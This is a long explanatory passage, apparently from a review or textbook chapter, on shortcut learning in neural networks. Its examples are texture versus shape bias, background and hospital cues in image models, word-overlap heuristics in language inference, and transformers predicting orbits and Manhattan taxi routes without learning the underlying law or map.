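ResNet-50 with basic training kept four-fifths of its accuracy when the images lost their texture, but little more than a quarter when they lost local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. A more modern training procedure, with more varied images and a longer schedule, greatly reduced the reliance on local shape without changing the network's design.

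The comparison between cues is not quite fair because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained, on a scale where the original photograph scores 1. The smoothing filter left texture at 0.52, while the finer shuffle left shape at 0.18. A network would probably lose more accuracy from smoothing if the filter removed as much texture as the shuffle removes shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces cues without eliminating them and that it can introduce artefacts.

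Part of the dispute is about words. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count the bottles' contours as local shape. Under either description, the older ResNet-50 gets most of its information from small regions, as Baker and colleagues also found for VGG-19. An analyst who assumed that ResNet-50 recognised whole shapes would still have been wrong.

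Removing a cue tests whether people or networks can manage without it, while setting it against another cue tests which of the two they follow. People lost only about 3 per cent of their accuracy when shuffling disrupted the overall shape, because they had other cues to use, yet they followed shape almost every time in the cue-conflict test. In the same way, a network can do without texture when it is missing and still follow it when it contradicts the shape. The 2018 and 2025 results for ResNet-50 are therefore compatible.

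Which result matters depends on the new conditions. If a network has to recognise animals in fog, which hides the details of their fur, what matters is how well it performs with less texture. If it has to recognise a toy elephant made of tartan cloth, what matters is whether it relies more on shape or texture when the two conflict. The claim that a network "uses shape" is too vague to predict how it will perform in both cases.

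Kim and colleagues offer another way to separate ability from preference. They made new images that show only a shape or only a texture, using ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each image they take the position r of the correct category in the network's ranking of all its categories, and average 1/r over the images:

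sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ.

A network scores 1 on an image for ranking the right category first and ½ for ranking it second. Texture sensitivity made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's total sensitivity to texture and shape, so the network was about equally good with either cue. On the original cue-conflict images, its preference for texture was 0.77.

Kim and colleagues present the lower figure as a more accurate measure of preference. They say it is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' findings, though they criticise that study for not fully accounting for fine texture. But shape and texture never conflict in Kim and colleagues' new images. A network that is equally good at recognising hourglasses by shape and strawberries by texture could still choose texture every time the two disagreed. The value of 0.49 also depends on which categories they selected. The new test is better evidence about ability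 than the old one, but it cannot replace the old one as a test of preference.

Separate scores for shape and texture can still explain a change in shape bias. Adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny changes in an image, raised shape bias on the original test but did not increase sensitivity to either cue on the new images. A network's shape bias can rise because it has become worse at using texture, even if it has learned nothing new about shape.

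### Later models and training methods

CLIP's results in the table are close to those of people. Kim and colleagues also tested three versions of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and three of DINOv2 (which learns from images without labels), all trained on much larger collections than ImageNet. They added a simple classifier to each model and trained only that part on ImageNet. All six models had a statistically reliable preference for shape on the new images, but on the original cue-conflict images only the three DINOv2 models and one of the OpenCLIP models did.

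Kim and colleagues expected OpenCLIP models to favour shape, so they attribute the unclear results to a failure of the older test. This assumes part of what the test was meant to find out. A statistically reliable preference may also be small. The results rule out the general claim that modern vision models prefer texture, but they do not establish that the models weigh cues as people do. They also do not cover conversational models, which combine an image encoder of this kind with a language model and could lose or add information.

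Other researchers have tried to increase the use of shape through training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture towards shape on small cue-conflict images when verbal descriptions guide an image classifier's training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training images follow the development of human sight. Both judge success at least partly by how a network chooses between conflicting cues, so the same check is needed to tell whether a better score comes from using shape more or texture less.

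### Animals in unfamiliar places

A network that has learned to recognise coyotes in ten places should also recognise them in an eleventh, because the animal is the same. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered when something warm or moving passes. They suit this test because the background at each camera hardly changes and no photographer chooses the scene.

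The study used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, where the same kinds of animal occur throughout. The network was trained on images from ten locations, then tested on images taken both at those locations on other days and at nine new ones. It misclassified 19.06 per cent of the animals at familiar locations and 41.04 per cent at new ones. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so differences in species probably did not cause the higher error rate.

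The network's success depended on the locations, and learning to recognise the places may be part of the explanation. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images closely around each animal, which removed most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14 per cent at old locations and 19.56 per cent at new ones. The difference shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double. The scenery around the animals can therefore explain only part of the dependence on location. Cameras also differ in lighting, flash and angle, and a close crop keeps these differences.

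In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them into others. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, fish and vehicles. In one set of composites, each object's background came from another photograph of its own class. In a second set, the background came from a randomly chosen class. Both sets contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them is due to what the background indicates about the class.

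Networks trained on all of ImageNet were between 6 and 14 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 82.3 to 76.3 per cent. Networks trained only on photographs from the nine classes lost between 13 and 22 points. Xiao and colleagues looked into whether the number of training images or ImageNet's finer categories explained the difference between the two sets of networks, and found no evidence for either.

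These are average losses, and the background mattered much more in the worst case. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. Because they searched for the most misleading background for each object, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary photographs would cause such errors, but it shows that a network that recognises an object in one setting may fail to recognise it in another.

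Networks can also use backgrounds to classify images. Networks trained on pictures with the objects removed classified 40 to 50 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. It scored 17.3 percentage points higher on such images than a network with ordinary training, but lower on unaltered photographs, where the background is usually a reliable cue. More accurate networks tended to be both better at using the background and less easily misled by it.

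Networks developed since 2020 still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted into increasingly unrelated scenes. They measured how unrelated an object and a scene were by comparing the weights that ten ImageNet classifiers use for the object's category with those for the category the scene came from. Every model, including CLIP, which was trained on captions, became less accurate as the scenes became less related to the objects, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related pairings.

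Because the measure of distance comes from classifiers, it may reflect their own confusions. Bersch and colleagues checked this with distances based on three models that had learned without category labels, and found the same decline. Distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words gave a different pattern, so the decline seems to depend on visual relatedness rather than on relatedness in meaning alone. For some backgrounds, mostly human surroundings, accuracy was even higher with less related objects.

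The experiment by Bersch and colleagues also bears on whether a model's errors reflect its abilities or its preferences. In one model that divides an image into patches, they examined which category each patch indicated before the model combined them. In some of the errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. A method that made more use of the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it. However, most of the drop in accuracy in unrelated scenes came from images in which few patches indicated the object, so making better use of the patches would not solve the whole problem.

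Ecologists can work around this difficulty by retraining the classifier for each new region. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, propose using a general detector to find the animals and then training a classifier on a modest number of labelled images from the new region. Building a classifier that transfers without retraining remains a research problem. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the Terra Incognita images, together with others from the Serengeti, to test a model designed to handle changes of region.

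### Hospitals as a clue to disease

Pneumonia can make parts of the lungs look cloudy on an X-ray, whichever hospital takes the picture. An analyst would therefore expect a neural network that detects pneumonia to use signs in the lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

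Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The high score had a peculiar source. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, partly because many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray. Suppose that a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Let p be the share of all pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and q the share of all other images that do. Counting ties as half, the program's AUC is

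AUC = ½(1 + p − q).

With p about 0.92 and q about 0.20, this comes to about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 on their test images. When they tested the jointly trained network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital could not help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

A second network, trained to tell the hospitals apart, identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image without them. This shows that the images contained information about the hospital, but not that pneumonia detectors used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the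 hospitals, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on images from the hospitals they were trained on when the hospital was a stronger indicator of the diagnosis. All the networks trained on unequal pneumonia rates did worse on images from Indiana, while the one trained on equal rates did about as well on both. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because the experimenters changed only the distribution of cases, whereas hospitals differ in many ways that could make a network less accurate. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39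 of the images from there showed pneumonia.

The network trained on the full collections from both hospitals used the hospital as a clue, but it also learned something about lungs. Its AUC in Indiana was higher than those of networks trained on either hospital alone, which reached 0.756 and 0.725, although the small number of cases makes this difference uncertain too.

The problem was more extreme in COVID-19 detection. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections perfectly predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on data assembled this way. Their positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications and their negative images from the NIH. The networks did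 very well on new images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did worse on the first collections, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then altered images to test what the networks relied on. When they swapped the left-right markers on X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always had less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-positive images, also raised the odds. Because these tests used individual images, they show that the networks responded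 to markers and shoulder position, but not how much of their accuracy came from each. Other analyses suggested that the networks also responded to cloudiness in the lungs.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) likewise found high accuracy on X-rays from familiar sources and poor accuracy on those from new ones. A review a year into the pandemic found that none of the many models was fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

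Since then, researchers have paid more attention to the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check an image collection for particular shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Using these networks, the researchers found that sharpness and contrast indicated the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This check covers only the cues its designers thought to include, so a collection with uniform contrast might still contain markers that reveal the diagnosis.

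Testing a network at another hospital is a broader check, but the network can pass by using a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray passed through the body from front to back or back to front, at hospitals outside their training data. If men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 cases at every hospital, a network could do better than chance there by estimating the patient's sex.

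## Models of text, orbits and routes that predict well without the underlying rule

The pneumonia networks relied on an accidental pattern in how people had assembled the X-rays. Language models have relied on similar accidents in collections of sentences. Networks that predict planetary orbits or routes through a city raise a harder problem for task analysis, because all their training examples obeyed the law or the street map that the analyst had in mind.

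### Guessing the label from half the question

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors". Whether the hypothesis follows depends on the premise, so an analyst would conclude that a model has to compare the two sentences.

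Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues checked this on two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). To build these datasets, paid workers were shown a premise and asked to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan and colleagues gave the hypotheses, without the premises, to a simple classifier that uses only the words and short word sequences in a text. It got 67.0 per cent of the SNLI labels right, and 53.9 and 52.3 per cent on the two MultiNLI test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 per cent.

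The clues came from the workers' habits. Many wrote contradictions by adding a word like "no" or "never", and neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or a purpose. For entailments they tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Even the word "cat" was a clue to contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many premises described dogs. The workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions, where the example of a neutral hypothesis had puppies running "to catch a stick".

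The classifier's success shows that the clues exist, but not that models given both sentences rely on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, scored 87.6 per cent on the easy examples in the first MultiNLI test set and 64.1 per cent on the hard ones. Some of this difference may arise because examples without an obvious clue are also harder to reason about. DIIN had also learned more than the clues, since the clues alone would have led it to the wrong answer on most of the hard examples.

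Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem. If someone removed every contradiction that contained "no", the word would become a clue to entailments and neutral hypotheses instead.

### Word overlap

A model can also use both sentences without working out what either means. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models label a premise as entailing any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. This rule gives the right answer for many pairs, but it wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".

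McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS around this rule and two narrower versions of it. Under one version, a sentence follows from the premise if it is an unbroken run of the premise's words, which wrongly allows "The actor danced" to follow from "The doctor near the actor danced". Under the other, a sentence follows if it is a complete grammatical unit within the premise, which wrongly allows "The artist slept" to follow from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The rules give the right answer for half the templates and the wrong answer for the rest.

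The best of four models trained on MultiNLI was BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, which scored 84 per cent on the MultiNLI test. On HANS, BERT was right at least 95 per cent of the time when the correct answer was entailment. When it was not, BERT scored 16 per cent on general word overlap, 4 per cent on unbroken runs and 16 per cent on grammatical units, where guessing would have scored 50. The other three models scored between 1 and 11 per cent on these misleading examples. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent on a sample of HANS. Paid workers averaged 76 per cent, but they did about equally well on both kinds of example, so the overlap rule does not explain their mistakes.

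The MultiNLI training data did little to push models beyond the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so it was right about 89 per cent of the time when it applied. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care". A model could handle those with another crude rule about negation.

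BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. It got every example with the subject and object swapped wrong, although other researchers had found the same version of BERT could match verbs to their subjects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to almost 100 per cent and its MultiNLI score stayed about the same.

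However, the additional training did not teach BERT to reason about grammar in general. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the training and tested BERT on them, the results were mixed. On a separate test of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the full additional training raised BERT's accuracy from 28 to 73 per cent on short misleading sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent on long ones.

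### Current language models

BERT still follows the overlap rule after standard training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports scores of 9.5, 1.4 and 5.3 per cent on the three kinds of misleading example, averaged over three copies that differed widely on the first kind. The best correction method that preserved BERT's ability to recognise entailment raised the scores to 55.5, 19.3 and 34.7 per cent.

Large language models can attempt the task from written instructions, without training on MultiNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several on HANS. GPT-4 got all the misleading examples of general word overlap right, which is strong evidence that it did not rely on that rule. It scored 73.5 per cent on unbroken runs of words and 80.0 per cent on grammatical units. A version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights scored 42.2, 6.0 and 0.8 per cent on the same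 three types of example, in the same order.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that asking models to reason step by step notably reduces their reliance on shortcuts. This Llama model, though, largely stopped favouring entailment without getting much better at telling entailment from non-entailment. On unbroken runs of words, its accuracy rose from 6.0 to 56.8 per cent when the correct answer was not entailment but fell from 99.7 to 52.5 per cent when it was, so the average of the two hardly changed.

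These models are now old, but *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, from November 2026, still finds signs of shortcuts. When researchers deleted all the nouns from the sentences, which removed much of their meaning, models that answered directly kept 36 to 72 per cent of their advantage over guessing on MultiNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, a test whose items people wrote to fool models. Memory of the test items does not seem to explain this gap, because on 368 newly written items, all eight large language models kept more of their performance on items in MultiNLI's style than on items free of its clues. That difference disappeared when the researchers deleted grammatical words as well.

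In the same experiments, models that ran on a provider's servers showed no sign of depending on clues in the MultiNLI hypotheses alone, a familiar shortcut, although they may have used other clues, such as word overlap. It is still unknown whether models that reason before answering generally avoid the pattern. Deleting nouns, like removing a cue from a photograph, shows only what a model can do with the clues that remain. HANS better tests whether a model would follow those clues when they conflict with the meaning of a complete sentence.

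Even newer models can do poorly on HANS when trained on a small dataset. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama and Qwen models trained on a small part of MultiNLI scored 39.2 and 45.1 per cent on the misleading examples. Adding general guidance about the task in ordinary language raised these scores to 47.5 and 50.3 per cent, which is still no better than guessing.

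Using language models to write the examples does not remove the clues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could predict labels from machine-written hypotheses alone. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses also worked better on other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, so the models' hypotheses may share patterns that are less common in human writing.

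### Predicting orbits without Newton's force

Nobody can write down a complete rule for when one English sentence follows from another, which makes it hard to tell how close a model has come to it. The rule for planets is known. Newton's law of gravitation states that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn this law.

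They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They turned each system into a sequence of positions at regular intervals and trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Over a single step, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

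To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalised from a small amount of new data. They call their method an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some generalisations over others. As a simpler example, suppose a counter moves along a row of five squares, starting at the left. "Right, left, right" and "stay, stay, right" both leave it on the second square. Each square has a label of 0 or 1, and a model is trained on some sequences labelled by the square they end on. A model that keeps track of the counter should give these two sequences the same label, and should be able to give different labels to sequences that end on different squares.

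For orbits, the counter's square becomes the planet's state, which consists of its relative position, its relative velocity and the two masses. The probe then has five steps:

1. Create 100 small datasets. In each one, the inputs are orbits and the labels are numbers calculated from the state by a random linear formula.
2. Train a separate copy of the orbit network on each dataset.
3. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits.
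4. For every pair of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

The measure of similarity is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over datasets D of [m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ)]²,

where m_D is the copy trained on dataset D. A value near zero means that the copies treat the two inputs alike. If the network generalises from the state, pairs that are alike for the oracle should be alike for the network too. They often were not. The network's copies made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in very similar ones.

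Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force itself. They gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. The formula for one was

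F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

and for another

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

For comparison, a very simple model received the true state and based each prediction on the two most similar examples it had seen. The search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples. The labelled examples therefore contained enough information, and the search could find the law when the predictions followed it.

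Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it had several laws of its own. All five samples came from the predictions of one trained network, and the search considered only short formulas. If no short formula fits those predictions, the search could return a different bad one for each sample. The first formula above does not even contain the distance.

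Another possible objection is that the orbits contained almost no information about the planets' masses. Light and heavy planets follow practically the same path around a much heavier sun, so a network trained only on positions did not need to represent the planet's mass. Several tests reduce this worry. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass made no difference, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do show which is heavier, and gave it some of the correct answers for each test orbit. It still did badly on the probe, and the search found F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

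They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models mostly did poorly at filling in the missing values. All three had learned from large amounts of text about physics, but the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces. The result shows that the models failed to recognise the law in unlabelled numbers, but not whether they could have applied it if someone had named it.

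A network that fails the probe can still be useful for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also tested a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its most likely move was almost always legal, but it scored lower on the probe than an untrained transformer, largely because it often treated different boards alike. The boards it confused tended to have the same legal moves. Yet when the researchers trained both networks to judge which player had more pieces, the Othello network reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the initially untrained one 75.4 per cent. Across different types of network, better probe scores went with better performance on such tasks, but the link was only moderate for judging who had more pieces.

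### Ellipses instead of forces

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why. In Vafa and colleagues' main simulations, planets did not pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A network could predict the next position by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing along it, without representing any force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer does this and what would make it learn Newton's law instead.

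Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word, so the network had to learn from scratch that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. When they tried to read the true coordinates from its internal representation of the symbols, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate distance r, a network can hardly calculate 1/r².

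In a simpler simulation of waves, they measured how this internal map improves with the amount of training data D and worsens with the number of intervals V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33).

By this formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The transformer no longer had to learn a map, but small errors built up from one prediction to the next, and the planet often crashed into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers but chose intervals because they worked better. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which trained the network to correct for its own errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than intervals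 for every amount of data they tried.

The improved network still did not learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues used linear probing, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. When the network was given 100 earlier positions, they recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

The force appeared when they allowed the network to see only two positions. Newton's law makes two enough if the interval Δt between them is short. If **r**ᵢ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step i, and M is the sun's mass, then

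**r**ᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ᵢ − **r**ᵢ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM **r**ᵢ/|**r**ᵢ|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Two points do not determine an ellipse by geometry alone, so the network had to learn how much the path bends. Linear probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9.

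This is the clearest demonstration that a change of design can lead a network to the law, but the task was easier than the one in Vafa and colleagues' data. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, while the suns in Vafa and colleagues' data varied tenfold in mass, and a heavier sun bends a planet's path more. Two positions would not reveal the mass, so a network restricted to them could not predict those orbits accurately. Liu and colleagues also knew what kind of equation they were looking for when they chose two positions. They describe the choice as a general assumption that the future depends only on the recent past, which is fair, but a researcher studying an unknown law would not know how much of the past to let the network see.

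Linear probes also show only what information a network contains, not whether its predictions depend on it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force would perform better in situations unlike those it was trained on, but their measurements of force and ellipses do not test this.

The network that saw more of the past and used ellipses made better predictions than the one that used forces. Averaging over many positions makes an ellipse less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two positions, so training for accurate prediction favoured the ellipse. Step 1 of the five-step argument was therefore false, because good performance did not require using the law of gravitation, even though the law held throughout the environment.

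Photographs of cows often show grass because of where people happen to take the pictures, and a data collector can break this correlation by photographing cows on beaches. An elliptical orbit, by contrast, follows from Newton's law whenever a single planet orbits a much heavier sun, so more orbits of this kind would also fit an ellipse. To distinguish the ellipse rule from Newton's law, a simulation would need cases where they disagree, such as two heavy planets that pull each other off course.

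### Taxi routes and detours

An earlier experiment by the same group used a street map instead of a physical law. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them as lists of directions, such as "north, east, north". They trained three transformers to predict the next direction, one on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks through the city.

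All three models passed the usual tests of whether a model has learned the map. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the first model found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. But predicting legal turns is a weak test, as Vafa and colleagues show with an imaginary game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

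They therefore compared the whole sequences of directions that the models accepted after different routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are possible after both, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same sequences. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the models scored 0.10 for shortest routes, 0.05 for altered shortest routes and 0.50 for random walks.

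Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. As a check, they also drew a map from correct routes in which they had changed directions at random, at the same error rate as the model's. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, which suggested that the model's errors were not just random.

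The detour test was the most relevant to practical use. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the experimenters replaced the model's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The shortest-route model completed 99 per cent of its routes with no detours, 69 per cent with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, and 8 per cent with a 10 per cent chance. The training routes had about 38 turns on average, so a 1 per cent chance per turn leaves roughly two-thirds of routes without a detour. The model must therefore have failed on nearly every route that included one. The random-walk model did far better, completing 74 per cent of its routes even with a 75 per cent chance of a detour at each turn.

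### A map that the model cannot always use

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal values and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from these values at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They could also predict which intersection a given turn would lead to in 89.2 per cent of cases.

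The researchers also replaced the network's internal signal for the taxi's actual intersection with the signal for a different one, and checked whether the model chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. It did so in 93 per cent of 200 test cases, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted the signal for a random intersection. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model's choices depend on the map.

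Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to how the model tracks its location. It stores signals for more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping form, so a strong signal for one also slightly activates others. This usually does no harm. But on long rides far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can dominate. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but impossible at the real one. Many of these mix-ups do not lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar signals.

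This could also explain the impossible streets. Vafa and colleagues' comparison used errors scattered at random, but the model's errors came from confusing particular intersections under particular conditions. Vafa and colleagues' test of continuations has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place. The model had correctly identified the place in all of them, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

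Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection throughout each ride raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In a version of the detour test that used the model's least likely legal turn, it raised the share of successful rides from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Losing track of the current intersection therefore explains some of the model's failures on detours, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed. In terms of the five-step argument, step 4 holds for the random-walk model but step 5 does not. The model uses the street map, but this does not guarantee good performance wherever the map is correct.

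A change in the training goal improved the map further. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller models trained on random walks, one of which also had to predict its own next internal state. They could recover the connections between intersections in 94.8 per cent of cases from that model, compared with 81.9 per cent from the other. The model with the added goal handled detours only slightly better, succeeding in 78.5 per cent of cases compared with 77.5 per cent.

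The models trained on efficient routes did worse than the one trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route model, which completed none of the rides in their detour test. For the model trained on altered shortest routes, the figures were 17.1 and 0.2 per cent. The random-walk training set was also the largest, so variety may not be the only reason for its advantage. But all three sets came from the same streets and contained no impossible turns. A taxi that always takes an efficient route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so a model can predict its next move without representing where most side streets lead.

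## When the best rule for the training data is itself a shortcut

The taxi model trained on shortest routes may lack a usable map for one of two reasons. Perhaps these routes are so regular that a full map would barely help to predict them, so even a perfect learner might not have built one. Or perhaps a full map would have improved the predictions, but training failed to find it.

A learner with unlimited examples from the training distribution and perfect optimisation would arrive at the training-ideal rule, the decision rule with the lowest possible error on that distribution. Statisticians call this the Bayes-optimal rule. The specification gap is the difference between the intended solution and the training-ideal rule, and the learning gap is the difference between the training-ideal rule and the rule that training produces. More data from the same source, a larger network or a better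 optimiser can close only the learning gap.

The accuracy that a network loses under new conditions, compared with the intended solution, splits up in the same way:

intended − learned = (intended − ideal) + (ideal − learned),

where each word stands for that rule's accuracy under the new conditions. Either bracket can be negative. A network too crude to pick up a subtle shortcut, for example, may do better in a new setting than the ideal rule would.

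### Why a perfect learner would use a shortcut

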